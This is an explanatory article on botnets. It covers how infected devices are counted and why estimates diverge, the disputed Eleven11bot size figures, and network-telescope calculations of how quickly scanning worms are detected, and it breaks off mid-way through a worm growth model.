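# How large botnets were when they were discovered and taken down, and what this says about detection thresholds

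## What is a botnet, and when does it count as discovered?

A botnet is a network of devices infected with malicious software and controlled remotely by someone other than their owners. Each infected device, called a bot, can be an office computer, a home router, a security camera or a television box. Its owner usually notices nothing, because the device keeps working normally while the operator uses its bandwidth, internet address or stored passwords. The word comes from "robot" and "network", according to *Botnet*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute.

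The earliest bots were harmless. *Botnets* (Plohmann, Gerhards-Padilla and Leder, 2011), a survey for the European Union's network security agency, traces them to Internet Relay Chat, a text chat system of the late 1980s, where they ran chat rooms and offered simple games. Later bots were built to attack other chat users, and soon they could flood a target from many machines at once. Self-copying programs have a separate, older history that starts in 1971. One of them, the Morris Worm of 1988, infected about 6,000 machines, probably a tenth of the internet at the time. The first botnets combined remote control with self-copying, though many later ones dropped the self-copying.

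### How devices become bots

A worm is malicious software that finds and infects new devices without human help. A bot running a worm tries to connect to many internet addresses, often picked at random. When a device with a known flaw or an unchanged factory password answers, the worm copies itself to that device, which becomes a new bot and starts scanning too. A botnet can grow very fast this way, but the scanning is easy to notice because most of the attempts go to addresses with nothing to infect, and some of those addresses belong to people who record the traffic they receive.

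Other malicious software depends on a person making a mistake. An email attachment that looks like an invoice installs the bot when the recipient opens it. If the bot then steals the victim's email login, the operator can write to the victim's contacts from the account of someone they know.

More recent botnets often don't need scanning or email to spread. Google (2026), announcing action against a network of hijacked home connections, describes two ways the malicious software gets into homes. Users download apps that contain hidden code, or they buy devices with the software already installed. The hidden code typically comes as a software development kit, a ready-made component that app makers build into their products. IT-Online's *Set-top box botnet hit more than 41 000 SA homes* (2026) reports that one botnet was already in the firmware (the built-in software) of more than 1.3 million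 television boxes in over 200 countries before any customer plugged one in. Infecting a device this way produces no scan or suspicious email, so outside observers on the internet have nothing to record when it happens.

### How operators give orders and earn money

In the simplest design, every bot connects to a command server, the machine from which the operator sends orders. One message quickly reaches every online bot, and the operator can see how many there are. Plohmann and colleagues cite figures from the security firm Symantec showing that, by 2009, 69% of observed command servers used the ordinary web protocol, which few networks filter, and the rest used chat channels.

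Anyone who takes over the server, or the domain name that leads to it, can cut the operator off. One way operators get around this weakness is to have each bot calculate hundreds or thousands of possible domain names every day from the date or other shared information. The operator has to register only one of these names, while defenders have to deal with the whole list.

A more thorough solution is to do without a command server. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* defines a peer-to-peer botnet as one in which bots communicate directly with each other to share commands. Each bot keeps a list of some of the others and passes commands along. Commands travel more slowly this way, but there is no single machine to seize and no single place where a defender could measure the size of the network.

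Botnet operators make money by selling stolen passwords and card numbers, sending spam, faking clicks on advertisements, and extorting website owners by flooding their sites until the sites stop responding, according to Plohmann and colleagues. Operators also rent out their bots to people who install other malicious software on them, so one device can belong to two botnets. A newer trade is the residential proxy network, which sells the use of home internet connections so that a customer's traffic appears to come from those homes.

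These businesses draw very different amounts of attention. Flooding a website guarantees that at least one outsider knows something is wrong, even though it doesn't take many bots. *10 Tough Questions*, a companion paper from the same year by Plohmann and colleagues, puts the number of machines in most such attacks in the hundreds. A proxy network earns more the less anyone notices it, because its customers are paying to look like ordinary households.

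### Who is watching

The people who find botnets are a mixed group, and each of their instruments picks up a different kind of behaviour.

A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses whose owner records all incoming traffic. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send anything there, so what arrives is mostly scanning and the side effects of attacks. CAIDA, an internet research group in San Diego, runs the telescope described in *Network Telescope*. It covers about 1/256 of all addresses in IPv4, the older and still common address format.

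A honeypot is a decoy device set up to be infected so that its owner can capture and study the malicious software. According to Plohmann and colleagues, a university team, Goebel and colleagues, ran honeypot software on 16,000 addresses for eight weeks in the winter of 2006–07. The team collected 13.4 million malicious files, of which 2,558 were distinct, and used these to find 40 command servers.

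A sinkhole is a server run by defenders, who redirect bots to it, usually by taking over a domain name the bots already contact. The defenders can then count the bots or leave them without orders.

Antivirus programs send back data from their customers' machines; Microsoft's removal tools supplied data from more than 600 million systems in the first half of 2010. Only internet providers, which carry the traffic, can match an address to a household, although one expert in *10 Tough Questions* found that several network operators could not do so even when given a list of addresses and times. Victims know they have been attacked but often prefer not to publish the details. Police sometimes seize the botnet operator's own records, which can be the best data of all. Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that passes infection data to network owners, describes in *News & Insights* the FBI's copy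 of the Qakbot botnet's database, which contained over 700,000 infections from July 2019 to August 2023.

A network telescope will therefore record a worm that scans its addresses, but may record nothing from a botnet ten times the size that spread through apps. This is the first reason to doubt that size alone determines when a botnet is noticed.

### Five events that people call discovery

When a news story has a botnet "discovered" in a certain month, it can mean any of several events, which may lie years apart.

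The first trace is the earliest recognisable evidence of a botnet that survives in recorded data, and often nobody recognises it until later. According to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, the Mirai worm began spreading on 1 August 2016 and had infected over 65,000 devices by the end of that day, but it did not become publicly known until the end of the month. To find a first trace, researchers need stored data and a way to tell the bots' traffic from everything else. Researchers at Merit, which operates another large telescope, and elsewhere found a distinctive fingerprint for Mirai in its source code, which was published in September 2016. When a CAIDA researcher searched stored traffic for the start of a new version of the Conficker worm, he had no telescope data for almost four weeks of that winter, and his recognition rule also matched some traffic from before the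 new version existed.

The first report is the earliest public statement that the botnet or its malware exists. It need not include a size estimate, which may come weeks or months later, once someone is running a sinkhole or has worked out how to query the bots.

Identification of the operator follows its own calendar. The U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against the alleged leader of Qakbot only after the FBI and its partners had crippled the network in 2023. (Investigators may of course know a name long before they publish it.)

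Disruption, or takedown, is the legal or technical action that cuts the operator off from the bots. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the FBI disrupted Qakbot by redirecting the bots' traffic to its own servers and using them to make the infected computers download an uninstaller. Other disruptions only isolate the bots and leave the malware installed. A disruption can take a long time for reasons unrelated to the botnet's size. Scanlon and Kechadi (2014), in *The Case for a Collaborative Universal Peer-to-Peer Botnet Investigation Framework*, estimate that after identifying a botnet, investigators might need hundreds or even thousands of hours of work before they can take part in it. They must then deal with hosting companies, which may not cooperate, and with courts in several countries.

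An invented example shows how much the choice of event matters. Suppose a worm starts to infect home routers. We can measure its size by its live population, the number of bots active at one moment or in a short window, and by its cumulative footprint, the number of devices ever infected.

| Day | Event | Live population | Cumulative footprint | Figure made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
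| 1 | First trace: a telescope records the scans, and nobody looks | 40 | 40 | none |
| 21 | First report: a researcher describes a file from a honeypot | 30,000 | 45,000 | none |
| 40 | First size estimate: a sinkhole operator publishes a week's count | 90,000 | 160,000 | 400,000 addresses |
| 200 | Police identify the operator | 60,000 | 350,000 | none |
| 340 | Disruption | 20,000 | 420,000 | 420,000 devices |

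Any figure from 40 to 420,000 could be defended as the size of this botnet when it was discovered. The figure from day 40 is larger than the number of devices ever infected up to then, because providers reassign internet addresses and one router appears under several of them. The figure from day 340 is a correct count of the cumulative footprint, but a reader would naturally take it for the botnet's size when the police shut it down, which was 20,000.

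The invented numbers are plausible. Partners in several countries disrupted Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet, in August 2026. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) gives a peak of up to one million machines, whereas *Peer Pressure* (2026), from CrowdStrike, the security company that carried out the technical part of the disruption, gives just over 15,000 infected machines.

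### The threshold question

If botnets tended to be noticed at about the same live population, say 50,000, that number would be a detection threshold. An operator could expect to be left alone until the botnet grew past that size, but not for long afterward.

A detection threshold can be defined using the share of botnets reaching a given live population that someone outside the operation has recognised by then. If there is a threshold, this share rises from near zero to near one over a fairly narrow range of sizes. That range must also stay roughly the same for botnets that spread differently, use their bots differently or face different observers. If the range is around a few hundred bots for scanning worms and several million for proxy networks, then "the size at which botnets become visible" is an average over unlike cases, and detection depends mostly on behaviour.

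Each bot may also have a small chance of exposing the whole network in each hour it is active. This chance is the detection rate per device-hour. If it is constant, a thousand bots running for a hundred hours create the same risk of discovery as a hundred thousand bots running for one hour. A fast-spreading worm would then tend to be much larger when first reported than a slow one, even if there were no size threshold for detection.

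To test any of this against real cases takes a date, a count and some knowledge of the networks that were missed.

The date of the first report is the best public proxy for when a botnet was noticed. The date of its first trace in recorded data is too early, because a trace doesn't count as a detection until someone has looked at it, and the date of its disruption is usually far too late.

The count has to be the live population on that date, but most published figures give something else, usually the peak, the cumulative footprint, or the number of addresses in an unstated period. Plohmann and colleagues advise against trusting a figure that comes without its method and time window, and note that large numbers bring publicity and funding to whoever announces them. Even good counts are hard to compare across decades, since the 6,000 machines of the Morris Worm would be a trivial share of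 today's internet.

Every botnet with a name is one that somebody found, so a list of famous cases cannot show how many others grew just as large undetected. It also leaves out small botnets that defenders noticed but nobody thought worth publicizing, and there seem to be a lot of these. Plohmann and colleagues report that throughout 2010 Shadowserver was tracking between 5,000 and 6,000 command servers and a total of 100,000 to 250,000 infected machines, or about 17 to 50 machines per server. This average is crude, since one botnet can use several servers and trackers miss many bots, but it is far below the size of the botnets that make the news. The closest thing to evidence about large botnets that escaped notice comes from those found late, where stored traffic or an operator's seized records can show how big they had been before they were detected.

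## How are infected devices counted, and how far off can the counts be?

Testing for a detection threshold requires knowing how many infected devices were active in a botnet on the day it was first reported, but hardly anyone can observe that number directly. Defenders collect internet addresses, identifiers that the bots send, or log entries, and then estimate how many devices these represent. Two reasonable methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more.

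Van Eeten, Lone and colleagues (2016) point out in *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation*, a study of Dutch internet providers, that there is no authoritative source on the world's infected machines to settle such differences, and that security companies usually keep their methods private. Researchers can collect their own data from outside a botnet by looking for devices that send spam or take part in attacks. This covers many botnets at once, but some of the devices turn out not to be infected. Researchers can also collect data from inside a botnet by intercepting the bots' communications, for example with a sinkhole. Nearly every device found this way has the malware (the main exceptions are other researchers' test machines), but the count covers only one botnet.

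### Unique addresses in a time window

The most common method is to count the different internet addresses that contact a sinkhole or scan a telescope within a given period. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed botnet size estimates going back to 2004 and found that most used this method, usually with a 24-hour window.

Providers reassign addresses (address churn), which makes the count too high, and some do it more often than others. Telefonica in Spain replaces about 90% of its addresses every 24 hours. In 2018 two-thirds of Deutsche Telekom's addresses lasted 24 hours, while Bell Canada followed no regular schedule. A worm that infected equal numbers of homes in Germany and Canada would probably look larger in Germany.

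The best-known measurement of this error comes from Torpig, a botnet that Stone-Gross and colleagues took over and described in *Your Botnet Is My Botnet* (2009). Counting each day's addresses overstated the number of bots by 36.5%, as Böck and colleagues recount, and the error varied between providers, so no single correction factor would work for every botnet. The 36.5% applies only to a one-day window. Over a longer window, each bot goes through more addresses, so the address count rises even if the number of bots stays the same.

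Researchers often respond by shortening the window to between 15 and 60 minutes. Few addresses change in that time, but many devices are switched off. People in Brazil, Germany and China are never all using their computers at the same time, so a short window gives a decent count of the bots online then but misses a good part of the botnet.

Shared addresses lower the count regardless of the time window. The devices in a home usually share one public address, and some providers put many customers behind a single address, a practice called carrier-grade NAT (network address translation). In four weeks of data on Hajime, a peer-to-peer botnet descended from Mirai, Böck and colleagues found that 9.5% of the addresses had at least two bots active at the same time. Two-thirds of the provider networks in the data had at least one such address. Unless each bot sends an identifier, nobody has a general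 way to tell how many bots are using an address.

### The largest number active at once

Another approach avoids the problem of churn by counting only addresses that are active at the same moment. The researcher treats an address as active from its first message until it has been silent for longer than a set limit, then finds the moment when the most addresses were active. Böck and colleagues set the limit at two hours for Mirai.

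Time zones still affect this count, so some researchers find the peak for each provider's network separately and add the peaks. Suppose a provider in Asia has 6,000 active bots in its evening, when a provider in South America has 2,000, and twelve hours later the figures are 3,000 and 5,000. The most bots active at once is 8,000. The sum of the two peaks is 11,000, which is closer to the number of infected devices, although that many were never active at the same time.

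Both versions come out too low when the observer has an incomplete view. They count a bot only if the observer sees it at the right time, so the peak often leaves out bots that rarely contact the observer's instruments. Counting unique addresses over a day misses far fewer of these bots. If an observer has a 30% chance of seeing a bot in any given hour, and the bot keeps its address for 24 hours, the chance of recording that address at least once is 1 − 0.7²⁴, or 99.98%.

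Even a perfect count of the bots active at once would give only the live population, not the cumulative footprint. In 2007 Rajab, Zarfoss, Monrose and Terzis compared the two on the same botnets. *Just How Big is Your Botnet?* (Monrose, 2007) describes how the team collected 1,400 distinct malicious files over 300 days, of which 1,058 were bots controlled through Internet Relay Chat. The team then built programs that posed as bots and joined the operators' chat channels. It had logs from 472 channels, telescope traffic, and more than 45 days of checks on whether name servers around the internet had recently looked up any of 100 command servers.

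With such logs a researcher can count both the bots present in a channel at one time and every bot that has ever joined. Böck and colleagues report that different methods gave vastly different size estimates, and that Rajab's team recommended combining several independent measurements. Turnover can produce such a gap. If a channel always holds 1,000 bots, and each stays for a week and never returns, about 43,000 bots will have passed through it after 300 days.

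### Correcting for address churn

Researchers can estimate how many bots a set of addresses represents if they know how long the provider's addresses last. CARDCount, a method Böck and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper, uses this idea.

Suppose that each address lasts d days and that someone watches the botnet for T days. An address will show up if the provider assigned it at any time from d days before the watch began until the watch ended, a span of d + T days. On average, such an address overlaps with the watch for d × T/(d + T) days. A bot that is online throughout has to fill all T days, so it uses (d + T)/d addresses. Turned around, each address stands for d/(d + T) of a bot. Since not all of a provider's addresses last equally long, the method takes the mean of this fraction over a sample of durations:

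hosts = addresses seen in the provider's network × mean of d/(d + T)

The researcher does this for each provider separately and adds up the results. With 24-hour addresses and a seven-day watch, the fraction is 1/(1 + 7), or 1/8, so 8,000 addresses mean 1,000 hosts. Each host has eight addresses in the log, not seven, because the watch almost never starts exactly when an address changes, which leaves a partial day at both ends.

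The host estimate depends heavily on how long the addresses lasted. If half of the sampled addresses had lasted 24 hours and the other half 21 days, the mean fraction would be 0.4375 (halfway between 1/8 and 3/4), and the same 8,000 addresses would correspond to 3,500 hosts.

The durations came from RIPE Atlas, a project that in 2018 had more than 10,000 small measuring devices, called probes, in volunteers' networks around the world. Each probe has a permanent identifier and reports its current address every hour. Böck and colleagues therefore knew exactly how many probes there were and could also use them to test the counting methods. The table gives each method's estimate as a multiple of the true number, so 1.00 is exact. For the last column, they randomly discarded data so that the observer saw each probe in only 30% of hours, which is more like watching a real botnet.

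| Method | 1 day | 28 days | 1 day, each probe seen in 30% of hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unique addresses | 1.14 | 5.12 | 1.10 |
| CARDCount | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Sum of each provider's peak | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Single worldwide peak | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Counting simultaneous activity is the most accurate method when the observer sees nearly everything and the devices are nearly always on, but it misses more than half the population when the view is patchy. Counting unique addresses is tolerable over a day but useless over a month. CARDCount is reasonably accurate in all these conditions, though its estimates are usually a little low. Its confidence intervals are less reliable because they only allow for random variation in address durations. In the tests with moderately patchy data, the true number fell outside them.

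Böck and colleagues then applied the methods to records of Hajime and Mirai from early 2018. The one-day figures are averages.

| Method | Hajime, 1 day | Hajime, 28 days | Mirai, 1 day | Mirai, 28 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unique addresses | 4,592 | 33,496 | 3,387 | 37,389 |
| CARDCount | 4,108 | 7,269 | 2,980 | 8,654 |
| Sum of each provider's peak | 3,096 | 3,521 | 1,837 | 2,673 |
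| Single worldwide peak | 2,974 | 3,169 | 1,700 | 2,335 |

These figures cover only part of each botnet. The team had enough data on address durations for only 36 provider networks for Hajime and 38 for Mirai, mostly in Europe and North America. Those networks held 1.5% of the Hajime addresses and 3.9% of the Mirai addresses. The figures are useful for comparing methods on the same bots. For Mirai, the highest figure is 16 times the lowest over 28 days, but only twice the lowest over one day.

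The paper presents CARDCount as 51.6% more accurate than its best rival for Hajime over 28 days, and 69.1% more accurate for Mirai. These percentages are the gaps between the CARDCount estimates and the sums of the provider peaks, assuming CARDCount is right. The probe experiment makes that assumption plausible, since real bots come and go and observers miss many of them. But the true number of bots is unknown, so the percentages aren't measured errors.

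CARDCount's estimate is harder to interpret when bots are active for only part of the measurement period. Böck and colleagues give the example of seven bots that are each active for one day of a week and use one address each. The method estimates about one bot, which is close to the live population but far below the cumulative footprint of seven. More generally, a bot that is active for L of the T days uses about (L + d)/d addresses, so it adds (L + d)/(T + d) to the estimate. This is more than L/T, its share of the average live population, and less than 1, its share of the cumulative footprint. The estimates for Hajime and Mirai over 28 days therefore probably lie between the two quantities, and closer to the live population for bots with short-lived addresses.

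### Identifiers and crawlers

A permanent identifier for each bot would largely solve the problems of address churn and shared addresses. Some malware does assign identifiers, but they weren't designed for counting devices. A Hajime bot generates a new cryptographic key whenever the device reboots, so one camera that loses power five times can appear as six bots. Böck and colleagues found that these keys changed too often to provide the true count in their tests, sometimes more often than the addresses did.

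Identifiers can also make a count too low. Mozi, another descendant of Mirai, creates them with a random number generator that starts from the device's clock and two process numbers. Two cameras of the same model can have the same values just after a reboot and so get the same identifier. To tell such bots apart, Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023) combined each identifier with the provider's network number in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*. Bots with the same identifier at the same provider would still count as one.

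That study tracked Hajime and Mozi for more than eight months with crawlers, the usual way to count a peer-to-peer botnet. A crawler poses as a bot and asks a known bot for the addresses of others. It then asks those bots the same question, and continues until it finds no new ones. Researchers can supplement this with sensors, which also pose as bots but wait for others to contact them. Sensors can detect bots behind home firewalls that block crawlers.

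A large botnet changes during a crawl, so a slow crawler lists bots that were never all online at the same time. Bots that don't reply slow it down further. The crawlers in the Hajime and Mozi study therefore ran two loops, one that searched for new bots every five minutes and another that checked known bots every minute. If a bot didn't answer for 15 minutes, the crawlers moved it back to the search list, and they dropped it after another 15 minutes. They retried each request up to five times, waiting longer each time.

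Even so, coverage was uneven. Running all the crawlers at once from one place reduced the data the Mozi crawlers collected, so the team set up another crawler elsewhere. Mozi bots also replied less often than Hajime bots, even after the team allowed for protocol differences, and seemed more affected when Chinese internet traffic slowed in the evenings. The same equipment could therefore give different counts for two botnets of equal size.

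### The operator's own records

*Master of Puppets* (Saito and Stringhini, 2015) describes what an operator's seized records can contain. It analyzes the server software of Cutwail, one of the largest spam botnets between 2007 and 2012, using source code obtained during a takedown operation in 2010. The database had an entry for each bot with an identification number, an address, and the times when the bot first appeared and when the server last heard from it. Another table held the number of bots currently online. An investigator with a copy of the database could find both the number of bots online and the cumulative total, and could probably use the timestamps to reconstruct some of the botnet's history.

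Cutwail's records could still overcount infected devices. A new bot reported its number as zero, and the server assigned it a new number and created an entry without checking whether the bot was genuine. Saito and Stringhini wrote a harmless imitation bot and tested it against a copy of the server in their laboratory, where 19 virtual machines could run up to 19,456 imitations. Doing this to a real server would have inflated the operator's own count. A device that was cleaned and later reinfected would presumably also have received a second number.

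Even accurate records can list far more computers than were infected at any one time. The Qakbot database that Shadowserver described covers about four years, so its 700,000 infections amount to about 14,000 new ones a month on average. The average number of computers infected at once equals the rate of new infections times their average duration, so it would be about 14,000 if infections lasted one month on average and about 84,000 if they lasted six. These durations are only illustrations, and new infections certainly didn't arrive at a constant rate.

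### Estimating the bots that nobody saw

All of these methods start from bots that somebody observed. Ecologists can also estimate how many animals they haven't observed. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and release them, then later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

The same calculation works with two lists of addresses. The estimated total is the length of the first list times the length of the second, divided by the number of addresses on both. *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) compared two such lists of addresses infected with the Conficker worm, both from 25 January 2009. A sinkhole logged 1.51 million addresses, and the telescope recorded 1.27 million scanning for vulnerable Windows machines. Only 580,722 were on both lists.

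Aben didn't calculate a total from these figures, but multiplying the sizes of the two lists and dividing by their overlap (1.51 million × 1.27 million ÷ 580,722) gives about 3.3 million addresses. The two lists together contain about 2.2 million different addresses, so by this estimate both instruments missed another 1.1 million.

The calculation is valid only if being on one list doesn't change an address's chance of being on the other. There are good reasons to think this was false for Conficker, and they bias the estimate in different directions.

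Some infected machines were quieter than others. Aben mentions one, studied by a different research team, that made only a few connections of either kind and could have been missed by both instruments. Machines like that make the estimate too low. Suppose each instrument has an 80% chance of seeing each of 1,000 busy machines and a 10% chance of seeing each of 1,000 quiet ones. Each list will contain about 900 machines, with about 650 on both, and the formula gives 1,246 machines when there are really 2,000.

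Other problems reduce the overlap between the lists and make the estimate too high. Some providers filtered the type of traffic Conficker used for scanning, so their customers' machines could reach the sinkhole but not the telescope. Some machines contacted the sinkhole through a proxy, an intermediate server, so they appeared there under the proxy's address. Others had no working route to the sinkhole, although their scans still reached the telescope. Address churn has a similar effect, because a computer might scan the telescope in the morning and contact the sinkhole that evening from a new address. If churn had hidden just 100,000 matches, correcting the overlap alone would cut the estimate to 2.8 million.

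Both lists could also contain addresses unrelated to Conficker. This was probably a minor problem at the telescope, where only one or two thousand addresses an hour were scanning for the same Windows service before the worm appeared.

It isn't clear which errors were larger. Aben concluded from the small overlap that neither list was close to complete, and the 3.3 million is best taken as a sign of that. Van Eeten and colleagues describe the Conficker sinkhole data as covering practically the whole botnet because they used logs that several sinkhole operators had collected over years, and they reasoned that most bots would eventually contact one of the sinkholes. That reasoning doesn't apply to a single day's log from January 2009.

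Even if the lists were perfectly independent, the estimate of 3.3 million would count addresses, not computers. Dividing by 1.365, the ratio of daily addresses to bots in Torpig, would give about 2.4 million computers. But there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio for Conficker, whose victims were in different countries and used different providers, and the adjustment doesn't account for several computers sharing one address.

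### Eleven11bot: 86,400, 30,000 or fewer than 5,000?

Address churn and incomplete coverage cause errors in counting bots. An observer can also count devices that were never bots, as happened with the Eleven11bot botnet in early 2025.

Nokia's Deepfield team noticed Eleven11bot because of its unusually large flooding attacks. Working from those attacks, the team reported on 28 February that the botnet had about 30,000 devices, mainly security cameras and video recorders. A few days later Shadowserver put the number at about 86,400, according to SecurityWeek, a trade news site. Shadowserver had scanned the internet for devices that responded on one network port with a short text beginning with "head" and ending in "1111".

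On 5 March the security company GreyNoise (2025) announced that this response came from the ordinary remote management software of HiSilicon-based devices, which many brands sell under their own names, and wasn't a sign of infection. The scan had therefore counted devices of this type whether or not they were infected. GreyNoise estimated that the real number of infected devices was probably below 5,000. Shadowserver suspended its counts and acknowledged in a note in its *Compromised IoT Report* (2025) that the response may be standard behaviour.

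GreyNoise estimated that the botnet had fewer than 5,000 devices, not 86,400, but it had direct evidence on far fewer. It had examined 1,400 addresses that another company, Censys, had linked to the botnet, and had seen 1,042 of them scanning or attacking its sensors over the previous 30 days. The estimate rested partly on figures for how many vulnerable devices were in use, and GreyNoise conceded that the true number could be higher, as Cybersecurity Dive, another trade site, reported. Nokia didn't accept the revision. Jérôme Meyer, a researcher there, told the site that Nokia's figure of 30,000 came directly from attack data, combined with the company's own scans to identify the devices.

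Later evidence favours Nokia. The network security company NETSCOUT found that Eleven11bot used the same command servers as RapperBot, a botnet known to researchers since 2021, and concluded that the two were the same. In April 2024 the Chinese security laboratory XLAB had registered several domains that RapperBot was programmed to contact but its operators hadn't yet bought, which in effect gave the laboratory a sinkhole. XLAB's *Botnets Never Die* reports a peak of more than 50,000 bot addresses in the most recent month of observation. Address churn could have inflated that count, but there was no reason for harmless cameras to contact those domains.

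In August 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, announced charges against the alleged administrator in *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*. (DDoS, or distributed denial of service, is the technical name for a flooding attack.) Prosecutors alleged that the botnet, which they also called the "Eleven Eleven Botnet", regularly attacked with about 65,000 to 95,000 devices. These allegations make 5,000 look much too low, but they don't prove that GreyNoise was wrong about March, because they are unproven and the botnet may have grown between March and August.

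GreyNoise was right about the mistake in Shadowserver's method, but its own lower estimate may still have been further from the truth than Shadowserver's. A mistake in a high estimate is a reason to discard that estimate, but it isn't evidence that a lower one is correct.

The same case offers rare evidence of how operators think about size. Prosecutors allege that the defendants tried to keep the botnet at a "Goldilocks" size, large enough for powerful attacks but manageable and, they hoped, small enough to avoid detection (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). If the allegation is true, at least one group of operators believed in something like a detection threshold, though their botnet's attacks still drew the attention of several companies.

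### How to read a headline figure

A few rules follow for anyone trying to use published sizes as evidence.

- Find out what the number counts. If it counts addresses, look for the time window. One day's addresses may overstate the bots by 14%, as with the RIPE Atlas probes, or by 36.5%, as with Torpig. A month's addresses can overstate them several times over. An address count without a window can't be converted into devices at all, and the 19 million addresses connected with the 911 S5 proxy network shouldn't be read as 19 million homes.
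- Treat a total from an operator's database, or from years of sinkhole logs, as a cumulative footprint. To get from there to a live population, one also needs to know how long infections lasted.
- A count of bots active at the same time is the closest to what a threshold test needs. It is usually a minimum, because it misses bots that the observer couldn't see at that moment and bots that share an address.
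- Check what a device had to do to be included. Contacting a sinkhole is strong evidence of infection, and so is taking part in an attack if the source address is genuine. Having the same software as known victims is weak evidence.
- Don't rank two botnets by size unless somebody counted them in the same way over the same length of time. Even then the ranking may be wrong if one botnet is concentrated in countries where providers change addresses every day.

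The last rule is the hardest to follow, because the published figures for famous botnets come from different people using different methods over about twenty years. In the Mirai data, two standard methods gave counts of 37,389 and 2,335 for the same bots over the same four weeks. So if one botnet first made the news at 40,000 bots and another at 2,500, those figures alone wouldn't show that defenders noticed the second at a smaller size.

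## How quickly does random scanning expose a spreading network?

The size of a network telescope and the rate at which infected devices send probes (attempts to connect to an address) determine how soon a randomly scanning worm will hit the telescope, so estimating this doesn't require a published botnet size. A large telescope receives its first probe when the worm has infected only a few devices. Recognising that probe as part of an outbreak takes longer, and a fast worm can infect most of its targets in the meantime.

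### The wait for the first packet

Suppose a telescope covers a share f of all IPv4 addresses, and an infected device sends r probes a second, each to an address picked at random. Any one probe misses the telescope with probability 1 − f. After t seconds the device has sent rt probes, and the chance that all of them missed is (1 − f)^(rt), which for small f is very nearly exp(−frt). So the chance that the telescope has received at least one probe is

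P = 1 − exp(−f r t)

The mean wait is 1/(fr) seconds. By then the chance is 63%, and it reaches 95% after about three times as long. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, calculated the waits for a device that sends 10 probes a second:

| Addresses in the telescope | Share of all addresses | Mean wait | 95% chance of a packet within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16.8 million | 1/256 | 25.6 seconds | 77 seconds |
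| 262,144 | 1/16,384 | 27 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| 65,536 | 1/65,536 | 1.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 256 | 1/16.8 million | 19 days | 58 days |
| 1 | 1/4.3 billion | over 13 years | over 40 years |

A network telescope with 4.7 million addresses covers 0.11% of the IPv4 address space. If an infected device sends 5 random probes a second, an average of about 0.0055 probes reach the telescope each second. The mean wait for the first one is therefore about 3 minutes, and there is a 95% chance that it arrives within about 9 minutes.

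When n devices scan at once, the exponent becomes nfrt, so if leaving a trace counted as detection, the detection rate per device-hour would be constant. At 10 probes a second, one device sends 36,000 probes an hour, and about 140 of them reach a telescope that covers 1/256 of the address space. By that standard, the detection threshold for such a worm would be about one device.

### Telling a worm from the background

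Unused addresses also receive a lot of traffic unrelated to a new worm, from faulty or misconfigured equipment and from people scanning the internet for other reasons. Moore and colleagues therefore also calculated the chance of receiving many packets from one source. If a source sends 30,000 packets to random addresses within a minute, the largest telescope in the table has a 95.2% chance of receiving at least 100 of them, while the one with 65,536 addresses has only a 36.7% chance of receiving any. Even a hundred packets show only that somebody is scanning. To recognise an outbreak, an analyst needs to see scanning rise above its usual level or be able to distinguish the worm's probes from other scans.

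In *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003) used one network's records to estimate the usual rate of stray probes aimed at web servers. A block of 65,536 unused addresses had received about 110 probes an hour. Scaled up to about a million addresses (1/4,096 of all IPv4 addresses), that is 29.5 probes a minute, and they set their alarm at twice that rate, 59 a minute.

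In one model of Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, each infected machine sends about 358 probes a minute. Only one probe in 4,096 reaches the monitors, so each machine adds 0.087 probes a minute to their count. About 340 infected machines together add the 29.5 probes a minute needed to reach the alarm level.

A larger telescope wouldn't change the 340, because it would collect more background traffic and more of the worm's probes in the same proportion. It would let an analyst trust a smaller rise, though, because larger counts fluctuate less in relative terms. The number depends heavily on the scan rate. Slammer, a worm that struck database servers in January 2003, sent about 4,000 probes a second from each machine, of which about 59 a minute would reach the same monitors. Against the same background, one machine infected with Slammer would set off the alarm.

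So this kind of alarm depends on the total amount of scanning, and only indirectly on the number of infected devices. The same ambiguity affects attempts to measure a worm. Moore and colleagues showed that probe counts alone can give only the product of the scan rate and the vulnerable population.

Background scanning also varies by service and year. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) reports that the San Diego telescope recorded between 100 and 600 hosts probing for web servers in any two-hour period before the worm appeared. That is far below the background Aben found for the Windows service that Conficker later attacked.

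An analyst can largely ignore background scanning if the worm's probes have a fingerprint, a feature that ordinary scanning lacks. The first version of Code Red, which began spreading on 12 July 2001, had one by accident. Its random number generator started from the same values on every machine, so all infected machines tried the same addresses, including 23 in the telescope. A newly infected machine probed all 23 within 15 minutes. An ordinary scanner would almost never pick exactly those 23 from the telescope's 16.8 million addresses, so anyone who knew the list could have recognised the worm from a single infected machine.

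The telescope recorded these probes for a week before they attracted much attention. Moore and colleagues began monitoring in earnest only on 19 July, when a second version of the worm caused a sudden influx of probes. Two engineers at the security company eEye had started analysing the worm without a telescope on 13 July, one day after the first version appeared, when they received logs of its attacks. At that point the worm was spreading slowly, because its copies kept trying machines that were already infected or could not be infected.

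### How fast a scanning worm grows

How large a worm gets before anyone recognises it depends on how fast it spreads. Let N be the number of vulnerable devices and I the number infected so far. Each infected device sends r probes per unit of time. A probe finds a vulnerable device with probability N/2³², because IPv4 has 2³² addresses, and a share 1 − I/N of those devices are still uninfected. The infected population therefore grows at the rate

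dI/dt = K I (1 − I/N), where K = rN/2³²

The solution is the logistic curve

I(t) = N / (1 + exp(−K(t − T)))

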